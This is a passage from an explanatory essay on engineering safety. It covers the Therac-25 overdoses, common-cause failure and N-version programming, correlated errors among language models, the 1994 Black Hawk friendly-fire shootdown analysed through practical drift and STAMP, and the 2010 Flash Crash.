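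A physicist in Chicago found the same mistake in the Therac-20's software after noticing that new students kept blowing the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to the way they edited prescriptions. The older Therac-20 had protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on, so the mistake was only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner therefore put less weight on this coding error than on AECL's decision to rely on software for safety.

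A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. The patient should have received 86 rads but may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

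### AECL's probabilities

AECL had drawn up a fault tree for the machine in March 1983. The company assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", but did not justify either number in its report. Leveson and Turner think the numbers covered only computer hardware failures. AECL had identified roughly the right event, but its probability estimate left out the software errors that would cause it.

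Testing could not have supported such small numbers either. If a machine works n times without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure probability is below about 3/n. To support a figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹, AECL would have needed about 750 million trials without a failure. The Tyler hospital treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, then had two in three weeks. The fault had probably been there for much of that time, but it was triggered only when someone made a correction within eight seconds, and the operator had become faster with experience.

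AECL made another doubtful claim after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. It could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position. After changing the design so that a single faulty switch could not give the computer the wrong position, AECL told hospitals that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks, as under an AND gate, and again left out software. They think a software error probably caused the overdose.

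The claim did harm by leading hospital staff to discount the machine as a cause of injury. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima developed striped burns after treatment on a machine with the new switch design. The hospital's physicist later cited the supposed improvement to explain why "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". The staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the burns.

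Meanwhile, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended a device to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. It would help whether the switches or the software were at fault, so its value was clear without a failure probability. AECL did not agree to add one until February 1987, after the sixth overdose.

AECL's later safety analysis included software but gave every kind of software failure the same rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. They are less critical of the analysis for treating any combination of software faults as a single event and assuming that no part of the program would catch another part's errors. The analysis led to ten hardware changes, including interlocks for functions whose code was too complicated to check with confidence. A fault tree can therefore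 be useful even when its software probabilities are guesses, because it shows where a software failure alone would be enough to hurt someone.

### Barriers with a shared cause

Suppose two barriers each fail once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, they fail together once in a million uses. Suppose instead that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The other failures coincide with probability (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009. Both barriers therefore fail together about 51 times in a million uses, roughly 50 times as often as if they failed independently.

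This is common-cause failure. The next table shows the effect of adding a third barrier or making both original barriers ten times as reliable. The right-hand column gives the results if the shared cause disables every barrier and still accounts for 5% of each one's failures.

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with 5% from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each failing 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 20,000 |
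| Three, each failing 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Two, each failing 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 200,000 |

The third barrier adds almost no safety, although the calculation shows it making the system 1,000 times safer. More reliable barriers do make the system safer, but they also widen the gap between calculated and actual risk from a factor of 50 to a factor of 500. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore make the largest errors about the systems that look safest.

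A shared cause of failure can be easy to overlook in software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. If the program that operates the machine also controls its backup, one mistake in the program can cause both to fail.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so a backup needs to be a different program. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says it stayed mostly within safety-critical work because N programs cost about N times as much as one. The method should greatly improve reliability if separately written programs fail independently.

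Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

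Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 126 such cases would have been expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from California also failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, fewer than one shared failure would have been expected.

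The programmers worked separately but made similar mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others missed one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Rather than blame the specification, Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

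Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average. In a group of three chosen at random, two or more would have failed on about 37, leaving no correct majority. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about one case in a million. The vote was therefore roughly 19 times as reliable as a single program, a worthwhile gain but far below the factor of 600 or more expected under independence. The experiment used short programs for one problem, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so these ratios may not hold elsewhere. Knight and Leveson also warned that their result did not mean N-version programming never works.

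Some designers use disagreement between programs as an alarm instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if two programs gave different results. This works when the system has a safe state to fall back on and the programs do not both produce the same wrong result.

### Shared errors in language models

Large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, have made software much cheaper to write. Shape of Code reports that, as a result, people have begun experimenting again with many versions of a program. But if one model writes all the versions, they may have the same faults, much as the students' versions did. Using models from different companies might not solve this.

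Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models and 42% of the time on one with 349. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

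These percentages cannot replace the 5% in the barrier calculation, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two good models will seem to share an error if the official answer is mistaken. But tempting mistakes also caused the separately written missile programs to fail, so they are still a problem for an engineer who needs independent barriers.

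A common safeguard is to have one model check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it had made the same ones. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. A different model can still catch errors, but a developer needs to test it on questions with known answers to measure how many shared errors it misses.

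Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, around 20% got none. Some of this agreement may be justified, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere. But the simulation shows how organisations that never communicate can still make the same mistake. Products that share no code can also fail together if they rely on the same model, or on different models with the same training data.

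### Accidents that begin in procurement

Fault trees and FMEA are meant for the design stage. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that normal accident theory and high reliability theory start too late, once an organisation is already using the technology. He argues that military software accidents often begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what to build. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors finish one stage before starting the next and users test the system only near the end. By then, a confusing screen or a known fault may be too expensive to correct. Late testing also gives users less chance to show how they will operate the system.

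Ding supports this with three accidents and a success:

- In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Their display gave its altitude but not whether this was rising or falling, an indicator that an engineer at the contractor had fought for in the 1970s.
- During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him. Training exercises had already shown that the system was poor at recognising friendly aircraft.
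- In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The crew had been confused about which station was controlling the ship through its touch screens. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for human use.
- In the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the Air Force scheduled flights with software that its own developers had built with frequent feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the developers made fixes within 12 hours.

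Ding criticises normal accident theory for focusing on unforeseen interactions, because much of the trouble in the three accidents was predictable. He also doubts that the experienced operators favoured by high reliability theory could have done much better with the same equipment. A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On the *McCain*, the captain got around the navigation system's confusing automation by using its backup mode, which removed safeguards. Under high reliability theory, such freedom to improvise would normally be considered a strength.

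The criticism is less fair to Perrow, who paid close attention to design at Three Mile Island, including the misleading valve light. Ding's cases are also too few to show how much the waterfall process raises the risk. That process was the usual way to develop military software, so it presumably also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. The only success involved one short mission, and Ding acknowledges that a mishap there would have had different consequences.

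The Therac-25 supports his view that the causes can long precede the accident, since AECL made the important decisions about software and interlocks years before anyone was hurt. But it complicates his remedy. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that entering a treatment took too long. AECL responded by letting them copy data with a few presses of the return key, and this shortcut later figured in several accidents. The operators had no way of seeing that the machine was dangerous, and one testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible.

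## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and accidents in loosely coupled organisations

Perrow expected failures in loosely coupled systems to stay tolerable, because slack gives people time to contain them. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The four aircraft belonged to the same operation, but the fighter and helicopter crews had little to do with each other. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, used the accident to explain how a loosely coupled organisation can have a disaster. Nancy Leveson and two colleagues then analysed it as a failure of control.

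### The shootdown

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and 12 other countries began Operation Provide Comfort to help Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq. The coalition banned Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. US Air Force fighters patrolled the zone, and US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies to a coordination centre at Zakhu, just inside the zone. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft tracked both. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, crews had flown more than 50,000 hours in the operation without a major accident.

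That morning two Black Hawks flew to Zakhu and then set out for Irbil, a town much deeper in the zone. Two F-15 fighters arrived to search the zone for hostile aircraft before the day's other flights came in. Their pilots did not know the helicopters were already there. The lead pilot picked up a low, slow aircraft on his radar and reported it to the AWACS, but a controller answered that he had nothing at that spot. The pilot also sent coded radio queries, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but he got no steady reply. When he reported the contact again, a controller said he could now see it too, but did not say it might be friendly.

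Each pilot made one pass to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and took them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm this. The wingman answered "tally two". He later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot then fired one missile. The helicopter crews heard none of the conversation because their radios were on a different frequency.

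An Air Force board took testimony from 137 witnesses, and commanders then investigated 14 officers. A court martial tried one of them, the senior director on the AWACS, and acquitted him. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. An official who knew the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. After almost two years of inquiry, "no culprit emerged", according to Princeton University Press's description of Snook's *Friendly Fire*.

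An Air Force task force identified two failures of individual performance: the AWACS crew had not given the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified the helicopters. The Air Force later barred both pilots from flying for three years. But no single person's mistake was enough to cause the accident, because several other people could have prevented it. One AWACS controller knew that the helicopters had left Zakhu, but thought they would stay near the border. The wingman had not identified the helicopters, but did not say so. The Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS, had the authority to stop the attack and knew that the fighters were investigating something, but did not expect them to fire so quickly.

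### Practical drift

Snook's theory, which Leemann (2011) summarises in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, has three dimensions: whether coupling is tight or loose, whether people follow the written rules or the logic of the task in front of them, and time. An organisation moves through four combinations of the first two over time. The last column of the table applies these combinations to northern Iraq.

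| Phase | Coupling | People follow | Northern Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Rules | Planners write rules for aircraft that might meet at any moment |
| Engineered | Loose | Rules | Crews obey the rules, although fighters and helicopters seldom meet |
| Applied | Loose | The task | Each group settles into habits that suit its own flights |
| Failed | Tight | The task | Fighters meet helicopters deep in the zone |

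Planners tend to write rules for the worst case, in which anything one unit does immediately affects the others. In practice, the units seldom affect each other, so many of the rules seem pointless. People follow them at first, then find quicker ways of working. They also learn from colleagues instead of the manual, and each uneventful day makes the written rules seem less necessary. Snook called this practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

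An organisation can remain in the Applied phase for years because informal habits suit loosely coupled work. People in each group know they have changed their own habits but assume that everyone else still follows the original rules. This becomes dangerous when a rare event brings the groups together, because each relies on the others to do things they stopped doing long ago.

On the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone and another handled aircraft inside it. The first was supposed to hand over each aircraft at the border. Crews did not hand over helicopters, which usually made only short trips just inside the border (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002, *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*). Two handovers on such a trip probably seemed a waste of effort. Skipping them caused no accident until the helicopters flew on towards Irbil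 and the controller responsible for the zone was not following them. Black Hawk pilots also routinely left their transponders on a code meant for flights outside the zone. According to GAO, other Black Hawk pilots said nobody had told them this was wrong.

The operation's good record was only weak evidence that this kind of accident was unlikely. By the rule applied to the Therac-25, after 50,000 hours without an accident we can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below 3 in 50,000 hours, or about one every 17,000 hours. This limit assumes the usual mix of flights, so it does not apply to days when fighters meet helicopters deep in the zone.

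Leveson and colleagues cite a more useful warning from a book by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the officers killed. In October 1993, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto the Black Hawks too often, and they urgently wanted radios that could reach the fighters. They got the radios only after the shootdown. So fighters and helicopters had met before, and the people most at risk had noticed the danger, which weakens the idea that drift stays hidden until it kills someone.

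Snook also warned that organisations tighten the rules after such an accident, which leaves more room for drift once the work becomes loosely coupled again. The US military took hundreds of corrective actions after the shootdown, and one review team added another 166 recommendations in 1995. Some of the changes were procedures that people could abandon in time, and others were physical, such as the new radios and white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades. The stripes are less vulnerable to drift because they work without anyone having to remember a rule.

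### Coupling that changes

Perrow's chart gives each system a fixed level of coupling. Snook treated coupling as changing with the situation, so an operation can be loosely coupled for three years and tightly coupled for a few minutes. He also saw loose coupling as part of the cause of the shootdown, because slack had allowed the groups to drift apart. Perrow had noticed a similar problem after Three Mile Island, where loose connections between organisations had muffled the warnings before the accident. Snook's publisher summarises his conclusion as "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization", which borrows from both Perrow and his opponents.

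GAO's evidence suggests that the situation had more slack than this account implies. The helicopters were slow and posed no threat to the fighters. The officer directing the day's mission said that the F-15s could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel. To slow encounters down, standing orders also required pilots to report unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, but the F-15 pilots did not do so.

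The pilots therefore helped to create the tight coupling themselves. The operation's commander said they hurried partly because two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown, and the rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had become intense. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off another interception. Poor discipline may explain the missing report just as well as drift does, although the two are hard to separate if nobody enforces the rules. GAO did not claim that a call to the Airborne Command Element would have saved the helicopters, since he already knew about the interception.

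This makes it harder to judge how much slack a system has. A queue in an online shop holds messages even if nobody remembers it is there, but a rule that tells people to stop and ask provides slack only if they follow it. Practical drift can therefore remove that slack before an emergency begins.

### Pressure towards the boundary

Snook explained how drift becomes dangerous. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered an explanation of why people drift in a particular direction. He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money beyond the first, people have more work than they can manage beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push activity away from the cost boundary and workers push it away from the workload boundary, and both pushes tend to move it towards the safety boundary. Surfing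 Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) reproduces his conclusion that under strong pressure behaviour "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance".

Both kinds of pressure were present in 1994. American defence budgets were shrinking while the number of missions grew, and AWACS crews were working at a faster pace than before. The crew on duty had completed one simulator session together instead of the required two, and some members had missed it. The session used out-of-date maps and rules, and did not list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. After the accident, the Air Force increased the number of AWACS crews from 28 to 40 and cut the time they spent away from base, so it evidently thought workload was part of the problem.

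Rasmussen and Snook differ over what makes the drift dangerous. For Rasmussen, an organisation moves gradually towards a boundary and may eventually cross it. In Snook's theory, habits can stay the same while the situation changes. The controllers were probably no more careless about handovers on 14 April than the day before, but the helicopters flew further, and a habit that had been adequate at the border was dangerous deep inside the zone.

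*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's idea into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he described. The pressures he proposed are therefore enough to produce drift in a model built on them, but this is not evidence that they caused any particular accident.

Rasmussen also observed, as Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises it, that people never follow rules to the letter, and that "human error" largely reflects the investigator's choice of an ideal procedure as the standard. If so, an investigator could probably find many departures from the rules on a day when nothing went wrong. The count of 130 mistakes on 14 April therefore means little without a count from an ordinary day, which the official reviews did not provide.

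### The accident in Leveson's model

Leveson's accident model is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson describes a loss as the result of interactions that violate a safety constraint, a condition that the system must always meet. Controllers, which may be people or software, try to enforce these constraints. A controller gives commands, receives feedback, and decides what to do using a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators' process model was wrong because misleading feedback from a light led them to believe that a relief valve was closed.

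An analyst using STAMP first draws the control structure, which consists of the layers of people and machines that give commands and receive feedback. The analyst then asks why the controls did not work at each level. In the shootdown, the basic constraint was that fighters must not fire at friendly aircraft. Leveson and colleagues drew a structure that ran from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, down to the four aircraft. They found that process models were wrong at several levels.

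| Controller | Wrong belief | Source of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | There were no friendly helicopters in the zone | Briefings, and a flight schedule without Black Hawk times |
| Controller for aircraft on their way to the zone | The helicopters were near the border | Past flights; he did not know the code name of their destination |
| Airborne Command Element | The pilots would ask for guidance first | The written rules required it |
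| Commander of the operation | All fighter pilots received the helicopter schedule | Briefings he attended with F-16 pilots |

The commander had unusually good access to the work he supervised. He often flew as a passenger in the Black Hawks, and the AWACS seemed to him to be monitoring them properly. He was also an active F-16 pilot and saw the helicopter schedule at F-16 briefings. The F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get that schedule because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. F-15s did not fly such missions, and their squadron leader had not done the same. The commander's experience therefore gave him confidence in a system that worked only for the pilots he flew with. There was no formal check of what each squadron received, which could have corrected him.

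STAMP also changes the explanation of the radio problem, from an apparent error by the helicopter crews at the lowest level to a mistake in coordination between the Army and the Air Force. The crews did not switch to the frequency used inside the zone, but switching would not have been enough, because the F-15s used new anti-jamming radios that the Black Hawks did not have. The commander testified that officers had described the helicopters' use of the other frequency to him as a safety measure for this reason. The written orders required F-15 pilots to turn off the anti-jamming mode when they talked to several other types of aircraft without the new radios, but did not include Black Hawks.

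The two services had separate control structures that met only near the top of the operation. The operation's mission had changed in September 1991, and a later reorganisation removed the post responsible for communication between the helicopter and fighter headquarters. Nobody replaced the post or updated the operations plan. The helicopter detachment had sent no representative to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months before the accident. Leveson and colleagues call this kind of mismatch asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not.

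### CAST and STPA

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), one of two main methods Leveson has developed from STAMP, is for accidents that have already happened. The analyst sets out the events, identifies the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, and draws the control structure. The analyst then finds out what each controller did or failed to do and why it seemed reasonable at the time, before looking across the whole structure for problems such as poor coordination, missing feedback and changes that nobody reviewed. The analysis of the shootdown follows much the same pattern.

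STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is for accidents that have not happened yet. It has four steps:

1. The people with a stake in the system agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. The analysts draw the control structure.
3. They go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out scenarios that could lead a controller to act unsafely, or prevent a safe command from having its effect.

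In the third step, analysts consider four types of unsafe control action, which Leveson and John Thomas set out in their *STPA Handbook* of 2018. The shootdown suggests an example of each:

- **A necessary action is missing.** A controller does not warn the fighters that friendly helicopters are nearby.
- **An action is unsafe in the circumstances.** The lead pilot clears his wingman to fire at a friendly helicopter.
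- **An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** An order to hold fire arrives after a pilot has launched a missile.
- **A continuing action stops too soon or lasts too long.** A pilot ends his visual check before he has identified the helicopter.

In the fourth step, an analyst might ask why a controller would fail to give the warning. Perhaps a mountain hides the helicopter from radar, its label disappears from the screen, and the controller assumes that it has landed. This is close to what happened in 1994. An analyst could have thought of this scenario without knowing how often radar screens or controllers fail, so STPA avoids the invented probabilities that spoiled AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25. But STPA also doesn't quantify the remaining risk, which makes it harder to decide which scenarios to spend money on first.

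Leveson's strongest evidence for STPA is a comparison at a fertiliser plant. A team of specialists had examined the plant with HAZOP, a traditional method in which engineers ask what would happen if conditions such as flow or pressure deviated from the design. They recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw in the automatic controls that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team, which did not know about the fire, then applied STPA to the original design information and found the flaw. The STPA team had less than half as many people and took less than half as long.

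This is encouraging, but the test favoured STPA because the plant had already had an accident that HAZOP missed. A fairer test would also include plants where HAZOP had found the important flaws, to see whether STPA would have missed any. Leveson says that few scientific comparisons exist and that more are needed, including tests of the performance of trained analysts and the cost of the analyses.

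### Two explanations of one accident

Snook agrees with Leveson's group about much of the shootdown. Both describe habits that had departed from official procedures and seemed safe until conditions changed. Leveson's group used Snook's book as a source, and its model borrows Rasmussen's idea of migration towards a boundary, so the disagreements are more informative than the agreement, which is not independent confirmation.

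Snook linked the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that had interfered with communication between the two AWACS controllers. Leveson and colleagues replied that crews did not normally hand over helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side. A working terminal might have led to a casual conversation about the Black Hawks, but the usual practice did not guarantee one. This objection fits Snook's own theory better than his explanation does, because it attributes the missed handover to habit instead of equipment failure.

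The STAMP analysis also includes causes that do not look like practical drift. The orders told aircraft to stay out of the zone until fighters had searched it. The Black Hawks had an official exception for their frequent trips to Zakhu, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. Leveson and colleagues also found that commanders had never established written procedures for handing over helicopters. AWACS crews therefore had no helicopter procedure to drift from, and had adapted the ones for aeroplanes. Snook's theory best explains the habits each group developed separately, while STAMP better explains the gaps that senior officers had left between the groups.

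Snook, however, explains the timing more clearly. The weak controls that Leveson's group found had existed for months or years, so they do not by themselves explain why the accident happened that morning. Leveson and colleagues mention, as one item in a long list, that the helicopters went further and stayed longer than usual. Snook treats this as central because it suddenly made the groups depend on each other.

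STAMP is also weak as an explanation because it defines accidents as the result of inadequate control, so an analyst who uses it will always conclude that control was inadequate. The specific findings are more useful, such as the missing schedule or the incompatible radios, because someone can check and fix them, but the analysis does not show which of these problems contributed most to the shootdown.

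### Drawings, witnesses and records

A STAMP analyst needs a control structure that someone can draw. This was fairly easy in the military, where officers had titles and a chain of command, but the drawing would not show that the controllers disagreed about who was responsible for unidentified aircraft in the zone, or that some pilots believed they had authority that the rules gave to the Airborne Command Element. An investigator therefore has to find out how control works in practice as well as on paper. When software comes from several companies, there may also be nobody with authority over both a web service and the supplier it depends on, whereas the Army and Air Force structures joined at a single commander.

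Snook's explanation depends more on witnesses and records, because an investigator has to know what people used to do and when they stopped. The shootdown left a great deal of evidence, including 25 volumes from the accident board and a recording of the AWACS radar data. But the threat of prosecution made some of the testimony hard to trust. On the day of the accident, the lead pilot said he had received a friendly reply to one kind of electronic query. Nine days later he said the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment fault. He had also forgotten to turn on his cockpit recorder. Leveson and colleagues depended on the same testimony and conclude that nobody can now establish exactly why the pilots acted so fast.

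The technical evidence was also incomplete, and even a good accident model cannot make up for evidence that is missing or misread. The president of the accident board said the F-15s got no reply to one type of query, Mode I, because the helicopters were using the wrong transponder code. GAO found that with the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have received a reply whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving replies from the helicopters at the time, and tests of the F-15s' equipment found no fault that would explain the missing replies. Leveson and colleagues repeat GAO's finding but apply it to a different type of query, Mode IV, for which neither the board nor GAO could explain the missing reply.

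Both approaches also depend on finding out what a controller believed. An investigator could ask the pilots and compare their answers with their briefings. In ordinary software, Leveson notes, the process model may be held in variables the program uses to make decisions, and an engineer can read these if the program recorded them. A learned model may have no variable that corresponds to "friendly helicopter", in which case the analyst has to infer its process model from its behaviour.

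### Control structures that change

A control structure diagram can go out of date, which seems a serious problem for a method meant to explain drift. By 1994, the official structure of Operation Provide Comfort no longer matched how people worked. A company that updates its software every day could have the same problem within a week.

Leveson's STAMP model treats a loss as the result of a process that changes over time, and it places controls on change within the safety control structure. She separates planned changes from unplanned ones. An organisation should review how a planned change would affect safety before making it, a practice called management of change. STPA helps because it records the constraints and assumptions that the change might violate. In 1991, reviewers might have asked who would take over communication between the helicopter and fighter headquarters once the post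 was gone.

For unplanned changes, she proposes assumption-based leading indicators. During the hazard analysis, engineers list the assumptions on which safety depends and decide how to detect when one stops being true. Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Tests had shown that the catalyst in the reactors did not react with ethylbenzene. The composition of the catalyst later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. While operators were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene during a restart, the two substances reacted and a reactor exploded. A check that triggered new tests whenever the catalyst changed could have revealed the danger.

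The same approach could have worked in northern Iraq. The AWACS crews' way of handling helicopters was safe only while the helicopters stayed near the border, so a flight plan for Irbil could have triggered a warning to the fighters. Software can make such checks easy. For example, if the owners of an online shop assume that orders will never exceed 1,000 a second, a program can measure the rate continuously and raise an alarm if it goes above that.

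This works well for assumptions someone has identified. Leveson acknowledges that the hazard analysis must be able to identify them, and nobody can set an alarm for an assumption nobody has thought of. Someone must also act on the alarm. Shell had already seen similar reactions at other plants after the catalyst changed, and the Black Hawk pilots had complained about the fighters six months before the shootdown.

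## The Flash Crash of 2010 and trading programs that became tightly coupled

Unlike the helicopters and fighters over northern Iraq, the participants in a financial market have no common commander. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Much of the trading that day came from computer programs that rival firms had written and kept secret from one another. These programs interacted only through the prices and orders on the exchanges.

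A programmer would call these trading programs very loosely coupled, because a firm could rewrite its own overnight without telling anyone. Each program reacted to changes in the order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell at each price. The order book did not show who had placed the orders. Firms also deliberately kept their programs secret from outsiders, which is the first kind of opacity Burrell describes.

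### The crash, minute by minute

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), worries about Greek debt had unsettled traders all day. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect against a fall. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

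At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes. In a similar sale less than a year earlier, the company had used human traders as well as programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

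High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 as the price fell 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

Few other buyers were left, so the fast traders began selling to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Unfilled buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed,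 the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Firms' programs had stopped automatically because prices had moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They worried that their data were wrong, or that there had been a disaster they had not heard about. They also feared that the exchanges would later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm with only one half of a deal. Some firms traded by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold, they could follow only some of the shares.

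As buyers withdrew, some orders to sell at any price executed at "stub quotes", placeholder prices, sometimes as low as a cent, that dealers post because they have to quote a price even when they do not want to trade. Some orders to buy executed at $100,000 a share. Prices had mostly returned to normal by 3:00, and more than 98% of the shares traded since 2:40 had changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, had executed at least 60% away from that price. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

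### How each safe reaction triggered the next

The fund's 9% limit would normally protect the market from a large seller, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from fast traders trading the same contracts with each other, so the program sold faster.

A simplified calculation shows how this can get out of control. Assume that each contract the fund sells changes hands n times within a minute, counting the fund's own sale, and that there is no other trading. For each contract the program sells in one minute, it then sells 0.09 × n in the next. If n is 5, it sells 0.45 and the effect dies away. If n is 12, it sells 1.08, so its sales grow every minute without any other cause. The threshold is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11 trades per contract. The fund and the fast traders become more tightly coupled when contracts circulate faster, even if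 nobody alters the program or connects it to anything new.

The fast traders were also a buffer, like the message queue in the online shop, because they held contracts until a longer-term buyer arrived. The regulators found that longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought between 2:32 and 2:45. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the fast traders and other short-term dealers together never held more than 6,000. The buffer was therefore about a fifth of the size needed, and the price had to fall until someone else was willing to buy.

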